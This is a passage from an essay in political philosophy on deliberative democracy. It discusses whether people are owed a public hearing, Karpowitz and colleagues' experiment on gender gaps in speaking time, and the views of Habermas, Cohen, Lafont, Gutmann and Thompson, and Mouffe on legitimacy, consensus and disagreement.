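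If debate is valuable for its results, the absence of the poor patients who stood to lose treatment was a fault because the commission lost useful information. If people are owed a hearing, the fault is more basic, because those with the strongest claim to a hearing mostly did not get one, while people with much less at stake did. The larger budget does not make up for this, because although the poor received a good part of the benefit of Oregon's process, they were shown very little respect. Gutmann and Thompson agree that the process should represent poor patients better in future.

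They also concede that a process that generally produced bad outcomes would hardly express mutual respect, even if citizens took part on equal terms. Its value, they say, would be like the faint satisfaction of playing for a team that always loses. This seems right, since a doctor who listens patiently to every patient but usually prescribes the wrong drug soon stops treating them with respect.

Gutmann and Thompson state this concession in two ways, which set very different tests. They first say that deliberation would fail to express respect if it tended to produce worse decisions than other processes, and then that it would fail if its results were generally bad. On the first test, public meetings would lose their expressive value if a committee of experts did slightly better, and a hearing would then be worth no more than its results. The example of the losing team supports only the second,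 weaker test, that the results must not be persistently bad. On that test, people can have a claim to a hearing even where experts would do a little better without one.

### Christiano's argument from public equality

Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, summarises an argument from his book. He thinks the purpose of political society is to establish justice through law and policy, and that justice means advancing everyone's interests equally. But people disagree about what this requires. One citizen thinks a just tax system would equalise incomes, and another thinks it would reward effort. Whichever system the legislature adopts, many people will be unable to see that it treats them as equals, even if it does.

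Christiano holds that a society must treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see, which he calls the principle of public equality. An outline of *The Constitution of Equality* puts it in terms of the maxim that justice must be seen to be done as well as done. Since citizens cannot agree on whether the laws treat them equally, they must be able to see their equality in something else, and they can if everyone has an equal say in making the laws. Christiano argues in the same way for basic liberal rights, such as freedom of conscience and association, and for a minimum income. Within this framework, citizens can go on arguing for their own controversial ideas of justice.

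He thinks that people have three interests in having a say. The first is in correcting for cognitive bias. People tend to judge what is fair from the standpoint of their own lives, so anyone without a say is liable to live under rules that reflect other people's biases. The second is in being at home in the world, which means living under arrangements that make sense to them. The third is in having others affirm them as equals, which others fail to do if they disregard their judgement while heeding everyone else's.

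This argument supports an equal say, but it does not by itself show that people are owed a debate. People could have an equal say by voting in silence, and critics of purely fair procedures point out that tossing a coin would give every opinion an equal chance. The interests that Christiano lists help to make the case for debate. A farmer cannot correct the bias of voters who never think about farms by casting one ballot among thousands. She has to tell them what the closure would do to her. Disregarding her judgement also largely means disregarding her reasons. So public equality seems to support a fair chance to speak as well as a vote.

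However, correcting for bias is partly a way to get better decisions, so the argument depends more on results than it first appears. Cerovac (2015), in *The Principle of Public Equality*, has similar doubts about calling Christiano's case non-instrumental.

People who have an equal say can still do something terrible. The political theorist Eric Beerbohm, whose argument Ziliotti reports, thinks that if democracy were valuable in itself, an atrocious law should seem slightly less bad for having passed democratically. But people can be more horrified when a democracy is responsible. Christiano replies that something can be valuable for its own sake but only under certain conditions. People usually think pleasure is good in itself, but may deny that a sadist's pleasure is good at all. Likewise, an assembly that knowingly strips some citizens of basic rights no longer treats people publicly as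 equals, so its decision has no value to offset the wrong.

Christiano argues that some democratic decisions have no weight. He gives the example of a legislature that forbids one innocent citizen to vote in an election or two. If every democratic decision had some weight, the legislature's decision might well outweigh one person's missing a couple of elections. Christiano thinks a court could plainly overturn it, which suggests that it had no weight to begin with.

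Ziliotti objects that limiting what the assembly may decide reduces the power of the members who would have voted for the forbidden decision, so a demand for equal power over decisions conflicts with a demand for acceptable ones. Ziliotti prefers the approach of Corey Brettschneider, who accepts that democratic laws keep some value even when they violate democratic values. That view is consistent, but it would be strange to console a disenfranchised citizen by telling her that the legislature had first given her a full and courteous hearing. The hearing might even look like mockery. It seems better to accept, with Christiano, that a hearing has its special value *whatever is decided within certain limits*.

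Christiano's discussion of permanent minorities adds another kind of limit. Some societies divide into groups with so little in common that the larger one wins every vote and never needs to compromise. Even if members of the smaller group can vote and speak as freely as anyone, Christiano thinks such a society violates public equality because they have no real means of affecting its laws. He recommends giving them partial autonomy or strong rights of consultation. On this account, a person's grievance comes from a lifetime of lost votes rather than from losing one vote after a fair hearing.

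### Elster's by-product argument

Some defenders of political participation value it because, they say, it educates the participants or gives them self-respect. In *The Market and the Forum*, the social theorist Jon Elster argues that making these benefits the main point of politics is self-defeating. He calls them *essentially by-products*, meaning that people get them only while trying to do something else.

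Elster makes a comparison with chess, where a player who claims to play for elegance and not to win is in bad faith, because there are elegant and inelegant ways of winning but no elegant ways of losing. His political example comes from the historian and campaigner E. P. Thompson, who was asked whether a rally in Trafalgar Square would have any effect. Thompson replied that this was not really the point. He said the rally showed that democracy was alive and gave people self-respect, and that Chartism, the nineteenth-century campaign to extend the vote to working men, had been "terribly good for the Chartists" although they never got their Charter. Elster answers that the Chartists gained self-respect because they thought they might win and took the struggle seriously.

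Elster accepts that people can praise an institution's by-products after the event, as Alexis de Tocqueville did in writing about American democracy, but argues that they cannot coherently give those by-products in public as the reason for setting it up. If a council invited residents to discuss the bridge so that they would become better citizens, and admitted that it did not care what they concluded, the residents would have little reason to prepare and probably would not become better citizens.

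This counts against the claim that hearings are worth holding because they improve people, but the claim that people are *owed* a hearing is different. The farmer wants to speak so that she can change the council's mind, or at least make it take account of her land, rather than because speaking would do her good. The council can tell her openly that it is consulting her because the decision affects her, and this does not spoil the hearing as an offer of moral improvement would. Christiano's citizens also aim at justice and the common good when they argue, rather than at displaying equality.

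Elster's argument does apply to hearings held purely to show respect. If officials had no interest in what anyone said, such a hearing would be as empty as a sham consultation, because officials show respect by listening with the decision in mind. Similarly, people can apologise because they owe an apology, but not if all they want is to have apologised. So officials show respect through a hearing only if it has a practical purpose, although showing respect is not the same as achieving that purpose.

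This is a problem for the bridge example. If the council knows for certain that the bridge must close, it cannot sincerely ask the farmer whether to close it. It can ask her when to close it or how to compensate her, and she has a claim to a hearing on those questions. If nothing is left to decide, the council owes her at most notice and an honest explanation. The claim to a hearing is therefore strongest when the people deciding might still change something, even if they end up changing nothing.

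Elster concludes that politics should be public in nature and instrumental in purpose. Someone who thinks people are owed a hearing can agree with him about what participants should be trying to do, and still think a debate may also be worth having because it gives people that hearing.

### Whether everyone gets heard in an equal discussion

The political scientist Lynn Sanders and the political theorist Iris Marion Young argue that discussion often fails to give everyone a hearing, even when the rules are the same for all. This objection is more damaging because it relies on a principle that the people it criticises accept, that everyone has a claim to a hearing.

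Their complaint is partly about style and partly about subject matter. On style, Scudder (2015) summarises them both as arguing that a forum which admits only reasoned argument favours people who already have power, including white men, and excludes people who use emotional speech or rhetoric. On subject matter, Young, in *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, describes how many deliberative democrats ask citizens to set aside their particular loyalties and look for what they have in common. Oregon's meetings did something similar when they asked people to speak as members of one state. A poor patient there might well have felt that "I am the one who will lose my treatment" was the wrong thing to say.

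Elster notes that when participation takes a lot of time and effort, the people who remain are disproportionately privileged.

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker describes a wrong that people can suffer even when they are allowed to speak. She calls it testimonial injustice, and it occurs when a hearer believes a speaker less than the speaker deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person the speaker is. Her main example is the trial in Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Tom Robinson, a black man falsely accused of rape in 1930s Alabama, testifies truthfully to an all-white jury. The court lets him speak, but the jurors' prejudice prevents them from taking him as a source of the truth, so a rule guaranteeing him time to speak would not have given him a real hearing.

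Evidence on how people argue partly supports the objection. Kuyper describes a study in which Marlène Gerber and colleagues scored the quality of what people said at EuroPolis, an event where citizens from across Europe met to discuss policy. Citizens made fairly sophisticated arguments and showed respect and concern for the common good, but their ability to do this varied by social class and region. Kuyper also cites Alice Siu's finding that the ability to make high-quality arguments does not vary with gender. That would suggest that if women count for less in a discussion, the quality of their arguments is not the cause.

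### An experiment on women's share of speech

Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) report in *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation* that women count for less in many discussions. They divided 470 people at two sites in the United States into 94 groups of five. They randomly assigned each group a number of women, from none to five, and a voting rule, either majority or unanimous.

Each group had to agree on the most just way to share out money that its members would later earn by correcting spelling mistakes. They could let everyone keep what they earned, guarantee a minimum, or share everything equally, and they knew that their choice would apply to their own earnings. Discussions lasted about 25 minutes on average. The researchers recorded each participant on a separate audio track to measure how long each person spoke. In an equal group, each person would take 20% of the speaking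 time. The results for the mixed groups were as follows.

| Women in the group of five | Average man, unanimous rule | Average woman, unanimous rule | Average man, majority rule | Average woman, majority rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.5% | 17.9% | 21.8% | 13.0% |
| 2 | 21.6% | 17.6% | 22.2% | 16.6% |
| 3 | 24.0% | 17.3% | 25.5% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 28.9% | 17.8% | 18.3% | 20.4% |

Men spoke more in seven of these eight conditions, and the gap was statistically significant in five. A lone woman in a group that decided by majority took 13% of the speaking time, about three fifths of what the average man in her group took. Under the unanimous rule, a lone woman came close to an equal share. The rule also helped lone men, and a single man among four women took almost 29% of the time.

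The researchers had predicted most of this. They think that when every vote is needed, a group expects to hear from everyone, which protects whoever is outnumbered, whereas majority rule makes the discussion more of a contest in which the size of each side matters. They did not predict the large gap in groups with three women under majority rule, and suggest that it was either chance or a sign that women need a larger majority. Each condition had only six to ten groups, and the researchers tested only for gaps in men's favour, so no single figure in the table is strong evidence. The difference between the two rules is more reliable.

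Karpowitz and colleagues have a good answer to the objection that some people simply like talking and that nobody is wronged by choosing to stay quiet. They assigned the groups' composition and voting rule at random, so a difference in talkativeness cannot explain why the gap varied with these conditions. Women also spoke less whether or not the majority already shared their opinion, so they were not just saving time by letting others make their points.

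Speaking time is only a rough measure of getting a hearing, since a person can say one sentence and have everybody take it seriously. The researchers also asked participants to name, privately, the most influential member of their group. Where women were the minority, a woman came top in 25% of groups under the unanimous rule and 13% under majority rule. Where women were the majority, the figures were 53% and 73%. No lone woman in a majority-rule group ever came top. The researchers estimate that 59% of the effect on the gap in influence came through speaking time. Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant found in *Gender Inequality in Deliberation* that, under majority rule, outnumbered women faced a bad balance of interruptions when they spoke, and that afterwards both they and others considered them less influential.

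Karpowitz and colleagues report, however, that Hickerson and Gastil (2008) tested the same criticism on jurors and found no differences between men and women. They think their own study found gaps that the jury study missed because they looked at the make-up of each group as well as the sex of each person. This is plausible, since averaging over all groups could hide a gap that appears only in some. Their participants were all white strangers without a moderator, so the gaps may differ in size in other settings.

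Sanders wrote that if some kinds of people routinely speak more than others, then "one democratic standard has fallen". The experiment found such a gap in several of its conditions. But the gap nearly closed in some groups when only the voting rule changed, so the experiment does not show that discussion has to be unequal. Nor does it give any reason to doubt that people are owed a hearing. If anything, the objection assumes that they are, because otherwise nobody would have grounds to complain about an unequal hearing.

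### Ways of making a hearing more equal

According to The Evergreen State College's course wiki *Elements of communicative democracy*, Young's remedy is to add greeting, rhetoric and storytelling to critical argument, so that people who share few assumptions can still talk to one another. Greeting acknowledges the other person before the argument starts. Rhetoric fits what a speaker says to a particular audience. Stories, according to the same wiki, can convey what people in a particular position experience, what they value and why, and how the whole society looks from there. Sanders similarly proposed testimony, in which people tell their own story in their own way without having to frame it as a contribution to a common cause.

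In Oregon, a patient waiting for a transplant could have conveyed more about what a low ranking meant by telling their story than most participants could have by arguing. But these forms of speech do not favour only the disadvantaged. Confident, educated people are often good storytellers, and rhetoric is a skill they have paid to learn. These forms would not have saved Tom Robinson either, since he told his story and was still convicted. A commission also needs some argument alongside a story to decide how to rank one patient's treatment against another's. Young seems to accept this, since she offers the other forms as supplements to argument.

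A moderator can deal more directly with speaking time by inviting quiet people to speak and stopping others from interrupting them. Karpowitz and colleagues point out that moderators often concentrate on getting every *view* aired rather than on making sure every *person* gets a share of the time and a chance to influence the group, and that they tend not to pay attention to gender at all. For the many juries and committees without a trained moderator, the researchers suggest changing the voting rule so that groups with few women decide unanimously and groups with a large majority of women decide by majority. This costs nothing, but only some bodies can do it, since a legislature that needed unanimity would pass almost nothing.

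Disadvantaged people can also meet separately first. In the experiment, women spoke for longer in all-female groups than in mixed groups where they were the majority, while men gained no such benefit from all-male groups. Karpowitz and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that women's organisations help their members practise political skills and take the lead. A separate meeting might have given Medicaid patients who would have stayed silent at one of Oregon's community meetings the chance to work out what they wanted to say.

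Separate meetings can make people who already agree overconfident. They also do not give people everything they are owed, because a hearing has to come from the people who make the decision. Patients who had discussed the list only among themselves would still need to put their case to the commission, and one delegate would probably not be enough. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, quoted by Karpowitz and colleagues, argues that a single representative can in theory bring a group's point of view into a discussion, but that in practice disadvantaged groups often need representation in proportion to their numbers, partly because their members do not all think alike.

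## The view that debate makes collective decisions legitimate

Even after a full hearing, the farmer whose land lies beyond the closed bridge could ask what entitles the council to keep her off the bridge when she disagrees with its decision. Deliberative democrats answer that a government may enforce a decision only if it can justify that decision to the people bound by it, with reasons they could accept as free and equal citizens. They think public reasoning provides this justification. On this view, a council that skipped the debate would not be entitled to enforce the closure, even if the engineer was right about the bridge.

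The philosopher Cristina Lafont, in *Is the Ideal of a Deliberative Democracy Coherent?*, explains the idea with an example from medicine. A doctor knows far more than the patient about a treatment but still needs the patient's permission, because the patient runs the risk and nobody else can consent on the patient's behalf. Lafont thinks that citizens run the risks of political decisions in the same way, so anyone who wants to decide for them is obliged to convince them first. But unlike a patient, who can refuse an operation, a citizen who votes against a tax still has to pay it. Deliberative democrats therefore have to explain how people can freely agree to a decision they argued and voted against.

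### Habermas and the conditions of fair discourse

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who died in March 2026 aged 96, did more than anyone else to revive deliberation in modern political theory. *Jürgen Habermas* (Pensky, 2026), a review of a book about his work as a public intellectual, describes more than seventy years of his newspaper essays, from an attack on Martin Heidegger in 1953 to a defence of a unified Europe in November 2025. Habermas believed that after National Socialism, Germans had a duty to build a democratic culture, which included criticising their national traditions and deciding which to keep.

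Habermas's theory of legitimacy starts from what he calls the discourse principle. It holds that a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it in rational discourse, meaning a discussion in which only reasons count. If a tenant agrees to a rule because the landlord might otherwise evict her, her agreement does not show that the rule is justified. Habermas applies the principle to legislation by saying that a law can claim legitimacy only if all citizens could assent to it in a process of reasoned lawmaking. The law itself has to set up that process, since millions of people cannot simply meet and talk.

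The political theorist Seyla Benhabib, a follower of Habermas, sets out the conditions for such a discussion, which Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, reports as follows:

- Everyone has the same chance to speak, ask questions and open a debate.
- Anyone may question the topic. At a meeting about when to close the bridge, the farmer may ask why the council is not discussing repairs.
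- Anyone may question the rules of the discussion and the way people apply them.

Nobody can fix the list of participants in advance either, because people the organisers left out can claim a place by showing that the norm affects them. In Oregon, these conditions would have given poor patients grounds to object to their absence, and participants who thought the rationing unfair could have said so without going beyond the agenda.

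According to Lafont, Habermas thinks people can ask whether a policy is just, efficient, or good for their particular community, and that each question needs its own kind of argument. People may also settle a conflict of interests by bargaining, in which case the moral question is whether the bargaining is fair.

Habermas's followers hold that the more equal, open and free from pressure a discussion is, the more likely its participants are to accept only what serves interests they all share. Citizens may therefore presume that the result of a fair discussion is reasonable, although Habermas allows that new evidence or a new objection can overturn even a rationally reached consensus. He and his followers admit that no real discussion will meet these conditions completely, since people cannot set aside all their particular interests. They treat the conditions as an ideal to aim at and to measure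 real discussions against. Estlund argues that anyone who trusts a procedure because it favours better arguments already relies on a standard independent of the procedure.

### Cohen's ideal deliberative procedure

Three years after his epistemic conception of democracy, Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, gave a more detailed account of the ideal. He holds that a decision is democratically legitimate if and only if it could be the object of a free and reasoned agreement among equals. To explain what such an agreement involves, he describes an ideal deliberative procedure with four conditions:

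1. It is free. No prior authority limits which proposals the participants may consider. They answer only to the results of their deliberation and to the conditions that make it possible, and they treat the fact that they reached a decision this way as sufficient reason to comply with it.
2. It is reasoned. Participants have to give reasons for making, supporting or criticising a proposal, and they expect those reasons to settle its fate.
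3. Its participants are equal. Everyone who is able to deliberate can raise issues, propose solutions and have an equal voice in the decision. Differences in power and wealth do not affect anyone's chance to contribute.
4. It aims at consensus. Participants look for reasons that would persuade everyone who shares their commitment to deciding in this way. If they cannot find any, they vote.

Suppose the owner of a town's only factory wants to turn the park into a car park and threatens to leave if the council refuses. The council agrees unanimously. On Cohen's account, this unanimity does not make the decision legitimate, because the councillors were responding to a threat rather than to reasons for the proposal. The decision might have been legitimate if the owner had convinced the council by arguing that workers had nowhere to park.

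Cohen also thinks citizens must be able to see the justification for a decision, a point Lafont takes from him. If a council has a good reason for closing a road but keeps it secret, it still owes that reason to the people who have to drive around.

### Whether the debate has to take place

Cohen's test is whether equals *could* agree to a decision, and Habermas's principle has the same form. Taken literally, this makes actual debate unnecessary, because a conscientious official could work out alone what free and equal citizens would accept, and impose it. A public meeting would only imitate the ideal discussion and would be worth holding only if it helped the official get the answer right.

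Rawls's example of gamblers suggests that hypothetical agreement is not enough to make a law legitimate. The gamblers' final holdings are fair only if they actually placed the bets, and similarly, a law that citizens could have agreed to has not necessarily been justified to them. But if any actual debate were enough, a meeting dominated by a rich landowner would make a decision as legitimate as a fair meeting would. A plausible version of the theory therefore needs both an actual debate and an ideal to judge it by.

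Cohen uses the ideal as a model for institutions, which should mirror it as far as possible. In *Deliberative Democracy*, Peter cites Cohen's view that citizens see their basic institutions as legitimate to the extent that those institutions make open public debate possible. In a passage reproduced in the blog post *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), Cohen explains what this requires in practice. Actual arrangements have to give people some confidence that reasoning will determine how a society uses its power, and gross inequalities of power destroy that confidence. People need free expression and association so that relevant information can circulate. They must also be unable to escape the result. For example, a firm that can cheaply move its investment elsewhere is unlikely to accept the discipline of arguing with its workers about labour standards.

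Lafont worries that theorists may set the ideal of deliberation so high that it has no connection with actual debate. If the ideal required complete information, no real meeting could resemble it, and people who had that information would hardly need to talk. She thinks legitimacy requires only that participants consider all the views and arguments available at the time and judge which side has the better case. Ordinary people can do this, although they often fail, and she regards their failures as reasons to improve public debate rather than abandon the ideal. That is fair as long as better arrangements can fix these failures.

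Actual and ideal debate can still give different answers about whether a decision is legitimate. A council might hold a sham meeting and then close a bridge that any fair meeting would also have closed. The decision is sensible, but the council has not justified it to anyone, and it ought to hold a proper debate. Another council might hold a fair meeting but close a sound bridge because nobody there knew that the engineer had misread a gauge. Its decision seems legitimate but mistaken, and the council should reverse it when somebody finds the error.

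Legitimacy is harder to judge when people dispute whether the debate was fair, because the losers can nearly always claim that a fair one would have gone their way. Nobody can know how an ideal debate would have ended, so the losers have to defend their claim in further public argument. This is one reason to value even a poor debate. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson concede that the argument before the invasion of Iraq was full of suspicion and that more of it would probably not have prevented the war. But because the administration had given reasons, such as the threat of weapons of mass destruction, its critics had something definite to challenge afterwards.

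### Whether a fair debate can justify discrimination

Suppose a legislature spends months debating whether to ban a small religion's public worship. Legislators who belong to the religion speak as often as anyone else, the others listen politely, and the majority votes for the ban. Deliberative democrats disagree about why this law is wrong and whether a theory of democracy should rule it out.

Pure proceduralists think that democratic theory should include only principles about how people make laws, such as equal suffrage, and the conditions that make the process fair, such as free political speech. They do not think religious discrimination is harmless, but they argue that in a democracy citizens, not theorists, have the authority to decide about it. If theorists write freedom of religion into the definition of democracy, they settle in advance what counts as discrimination and whether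 anything could outweigh it, and citizens lose the right to settle these questions. The questions can be difficult. For example, people disagree in good faith about whether an animal welfare law discriminates against a religion if it forbids that religion's method of slaughter.

One reply to the proceduralists is that the ban could not survive a perfectly deliberative debate. Cohen requires participants to look for reasons that would persuade everyone, and "your religion is false" would not persuade its members. According to Mouffe, Cohen regards liberal values as part of democracy rather than as constraints on it. Habermas similarly refuses to rank individual rights and popular rule, arguing that self-government protects people's rights and that people need those rights to govern themselves.

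This answer works only if the conditions of good debate already have a good deal of moral content. Gutmann and Thompson (2002), in *Pourquoi la démocratie délibérative est-elle différente ?*, complain that proceduralists often introduce substantive principles without acknowledging it, by treating them as conditions of a fair process. Free speech is easy to defend this way because nobody can debate without it. Freedom of religion is harder, since people forbidden to worship can still speak and vote. So a theorist who wants to rule out a ban on worship has to appeal to something beyond the needs of debate, such as the equal standing of its participants.

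Gutmann and Thompson also argue that procedural principles are as moral and as open to dispute as any others. If majority rule is better than minority rule, that is for moral reasons, such as the freedom and equality of citizens. The same reasons count against banning a religion. A theorist who insists on majority rule therefore pre-empts the citizens' judgement just as much as one who insists on religious freedom.

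Gutmann and Thompson conclude that citizens should treat both kinds of principle as provisional, meaning open to challenge and revision through further deliberation. One worry is that a minority could then lose its freedom whenever a debate went against it. They reply that some principles are much more settled than others. People don't have to argue about slavery again in every generation, because the case against it has withstood challenge in the past and there is no reason to think it could not do so today. People can also be required to respect a principle while they debate it.

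The idea that all principles are provisional is a better answer to the proceduralists than to the minority. Members of the small religion want to know whether a court can strike down the ban tomorrow, and the idea does not settle that question. Lafont thinks the deliberative ideal is compatible with judicial review, but she leaves open how a society should organise challenges to majority decisions.

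Still, the proceduralists seem to be wrong about the clear cases. They leave lawmaking to citizens because citizens are equals, and a law that gives some citizens lower standing undermines this reason for deferring to the vote. Their argument is much stronger for the law about slaughter, where people disagree about whether it treats anyone unequally.

### Whether a debate that ends in disagreement has failed

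Cohen asks participants to aim at consensus but expects that they will often have to vote. In *Deliberation and disagreement*, Landemore and the social scientist Scott Page write that early deliberative theorists treated consensus as the goal of deliberation, but that many now think it is unachievable and would be undesirable anyway.

Landemore and Page point out that consensus can mean a goal participants pursue, a stopping rule that determines when the discussion may end, or an outcome the discussion happens to produce. In *12 Angry Men*, the jurors' stopping rule was unanimity. Juror 8's goal was to find out whether the evidence was sound, and the others' agreement with him was an outcome of that inquiry.

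Estlund and Landemore set out the objections to each meaning in *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation*. A unanimity rule lets one stubborn person block a decision that everyone else supports. Participants who aim for agreement may press doubters to give in, or may hide their own doubts. Even agreement that nobody sought can be a bad sign, because like-minded people may have talked one another into a stronger version of what they already believed.

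Landemore and Page think the value of consensus depends on the task. When people are trying to solve a problem, agreement on one solution is encouraging because it suggests that nobody can think of a better one. But when a group is trying to predict something, such as the traffic over a new bridge, and several forecasting methods are about equally plausible, it will predict better by combining the results than by arguing until everyone adopts one method. Landemore and Page call this useful disagreement positive dissensus.

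Disagreement also raises a problem for legitimacy, separate from the problem of getting the right answer, because the losers have to obey. Lafont argues that deliberative democrats cannot avoid this problem by giving up on consensus, since democracy itself requires the consent of everyone the law binds. One solution is to let people consent for different reasons. Lafont accepts this for some questions, such as whether a town should spend its money on a sports centre or new roads, where the losers can accept the result just because the vote was fair. She does not think this is enough for questions like capital punishment, where debate would contribute nothing if the losers accepted the decision only because the vote was fair.

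Lafont prefers a solution she takes from Habermas, in which a majority vote after a debate shows which side has the burden of proof.

1. Citizens owe one another a justification for the laws they impose.
2. When the time comes to decide, the minority has failed to convince most people that the majority's proposal is wrong.
3. By the minority's own standard of public justification, this is a failure, and it gives them a reason to accept the decision for now.
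4. They do not have to concede that they are mistaken, because a good case can fail to convince people.
5. The majority has not convinced the minority either, so the minority must always have an effective chance to reopen the question with new arguments.

Lafont thinks decisions should depend on the quality of the arguments rather than on who makes them, so she does not support permanent vetoes for particular groups. She allows that if social conditions produce a minority that always loses, a temporary veto might be compatible with the ideal.

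This explains well how someone can obey a law and honestly go on opposing it, but it assumes that the majority listened. The jurors who disbelieved Tom Robinson did not show that his testimony was weak. Lafont agrees that a vote has this significance only if the debate was open to everyone and responsive to argument. When prejudice decides the vote, the losers have no such reason to accept it, though they may still have other reasons to obey, such as keeping the peace.

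### Agreement about what is at issue

People who cannot agree on what to do may still agree on what they are arguing about. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, the political scientists Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) call this meta-consensus, which they distinguish from ordinary consensus, and think that good deliberation ought to produce it.

| Subject | Consensus | Meta-consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Values | People agree on which values should come first | People recognise one another's values as legitimate |
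| Beliefs | People agree on what a policy would do | People accept that the disputed beliefs are credible and relevant |
| Preferences | People agree on what to do | People agree on what the choice is, such as which options are acceptable |

Their example is the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through a World Heritage area in the tropical far northeast of Australia. In 2000, a citizens' jury of twelve people spent four days considering its future. The options were to surface it with bitumen, upgrade it with gravel, stabilise its steep slopes, leave it alone, or close it. Before and after the four days, each juror ranked these options and sorted 42 statements about the road by how much they agreed with them.

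The jurors did not reach a consensus. At the start, two ranked closing the road first and seven ranked it last. At the end, seven ranked it first and nobody ranked it last, but the other five still preferred to keep the road in some form. Their understanding of the problem changed more. Opponents of the road had claimed that erosion from it was ruining the coral reefs, and supporters had claimed that it gave isolated residents essential access. All twelve jurors leaned towards both claims beforehand and against both afterwards. They had taken into account that residents could use another route inland, and they now worried more that the road would open up the rainforest to development. By the end, they saw the main choice as whether to close the road.

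Niemeyer and Dryzek also tested whether jurors who saw the issue similarly wanted similar things done about it. For every pair of jurors, they measured how similarly the two had sorted the statements and how similarly they had ranked the policy options. These were almost unrelated before the deliberation (a correlation of -0.12) but strongly related afterwards (0.75), so similarity in views accounted for 56% of the variation in agreement about policy, up from 1%. They conclude that by the end, jurors who agreed about the road mostly agreed for the same reasons, and those who disagreed could trace their disagreement to different reasons.

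This is a promising way to judge a debate that ends in a split vote, but the evidence comes from one jury of twelve. Each juror appears in eleven of the 66 pairs, so the correlation is less secure than it would be with 66 independent pairs. No comparison group studied the same information without discussing it, so the jurors might have become as consistent by reading alone.

The result also does not quite fit the definition of meta-consensus. Niemeyer and Dryzek think that people should accept the credibility of one another's disputed beliefs, and suggest that this could mean treating residents' claims about the effects of pollution as just as valid as epidemiological evidence that contradicts them. But the jurors seem to have made progress partly by rejecting two claims that they had found credible. Agreement about what is relevant is more valuable when people have tested the claims than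 when they have accepted them out of politeness.

### Narrowing moral disagreement

Gutmann and Thompson accept that some moral disagreements will last however well people deliberate. They call a disagreement deliberative when nobody can reasonably reject any of the opposing views, and they give abortion as an example of a conflict between basic values. In these cases they ask citizens to practise an economy of moral disagreement by looking for justifications that minimise their differences with their opponents. Citizens can keep their core convictions while looking for common ground on related policies, as supporters and critics of the Iraq war could do on reconstruction.

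Gutmann and Thompson illustrate this with same-sex unions, writing when very few countries allowed same-sex marriage. The state would give all couples the same legal rights but would not make religious associations recognise any union. People could still argue that marriage should be only between a man and a woman. They admit that this would not satisfy everyone. Some citizens would want the law to stop religious associations from discriminating, and others would insist that the state use the word "marriage" for every couple.

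Gutmann and Thompson do not want citizens to economise on every disagreement. In their view, if some people want to exclude black people or Jews from associations, a democracy should reaffirm its commitment to equal treatment. But citizens will often disagree about whether a dispute is like that one or is a reasonable disagreement like the one over abortion. Many supporters of same-sex marriage would say that a compromise over the word "marriage" treated plain discrimination as a reasonable difference of opinion. Opponents who narrow their differences may also agree on something unfair to people who are not part of the discussion. So it makes sense to ask who a compromise would harm before using the principle.

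Other deliberative democrats think Gutmann and Thompson give up too early on a common good that goes beyond fair terms of cooperation. These consensus democrats, who often draw on republican or communitarian ideas, want citizens to pursue that good. They know citizens will seldom achieve it, but they see each failure as a defect to correct. They worry that people who settle for fair terms will become passive consumers who never engage with one another's deepest beliefs. Gutmann and Thompson side with the pluralists, who reply that only repression could remove deep moral differences from politics.

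### Mouffe's objection that consensus hides conflict

The Belgian political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that a rational consensus that includes everyone is impossible even in principle. She agrees with deliberative democrats that politics is more than a procedure for combining interests, but she thinks Rawls and Habermas both misunderstand conflict because they treat the obstacles to such a consensus as merely practical.

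In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, Mouffe argues that every social order excludes other possible orders and expresses particular relations of power. Over time, people forget that anybody chose the order, and it comes to seem natural. Politics, she argues, also has no "we" without a "they". So in her view, when people say that everyone reasonable agrees, they are describing the victory of one side and hiding the exclusion of the other. She adds that people enter politics through passions and shared identities, which theorists of rational argument neglect. In 2000, she pointed to growing support for far-right parties in Europe and widespread cynicism about politicians, and warned that democratic theorists were not equipped to understand them.

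Chantal Mouffe proposes what she calls agonistic pluralism, from the Greek word for a contest. She argues that opponents should treat one another as adversaries with a right to fight for their ideas, not as enemies to destroy. She also wants parties to offer voters real alternatives, so that strong feelings have a democratic outlet.

Deliberative democrats can answer part of this easily. Gutmann and Thompson do not expect consensus, and they too fear that pursuing too much of it leads to repression. Lafont counts on permanent opposition to keep majority decisions open to challenge. Cohen leaves power out of his ideal procedure, but he does so to show what is wrong with actual debates in which power decides. Without some idea of what discussion without domination would be like, it is hard to explain why it matters that a firm can silence its workers by threatening to leave.

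Mouffe also needs some consensus, since she accepts in the Electra essay that democracy cannot survive unless people share an allegiance to its basic values and institutions. Adversaries who don't at least roughly agree on those values become enemies. If someone asks why they should accept liberty and equality for people they despise, Mouffe can say that every order rests on power, but that is no reason to prefer a democratic order. A deliberative democrat can at least try to offer a reason.

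Her objection is harder to answer when it concerns the word "reasonable". Deliberative democrats look for reasons that no reasonable person could reject, so whoever decides what counts as reasonable can exclude opponents before the debate begins. Benhabib's conditions let participants challenge the rules, but only by giving reasons to people who already accept those rules. Fair debate is still possible, but the objection does mean that a council that closes the bridge by nine votes to six should publish the count and the minority's arguments rather than announce that the town has reached an agreement.

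## Views that require both a fair process and good results

A council can debate the bridge fairly, vote nine to six to close it, and be wrong. People who value debate for finding the truth will count that meeting as a failure, while those who think fair public reasoning makes decisions legitimate will say the farmer still has to respect the closure. Several philosophers combine these views, holding that a mistaken decision can be binding, but only if the procedure behind it is fair and also tends to get things right.

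Estlund gave the best-known argument for this position in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* (1997). He argues by elimination, rejecting attempts to explain the legitimacy of democratic decisions by fairness alone, by fairness plus discussion, and by the recognition of good reasons. He then rejects correctness as the standard because it asks too much.

### The coin flip

Suppose a council that wants above all to be fair must decide whether to close a bridge. It could toss a coin, which is quick and cheap and favours nobody. But few people would think that the toss gave the farmer much reason to accept a closure, or gave the council much justification for fining her if she drove across. Estlund concludes that anyone who finds the coin unsuitable wants more from the procedure than fairness. A vote is no fairer than a coin toss, so fairness cannot be what gives a vote's results much legitimacy.

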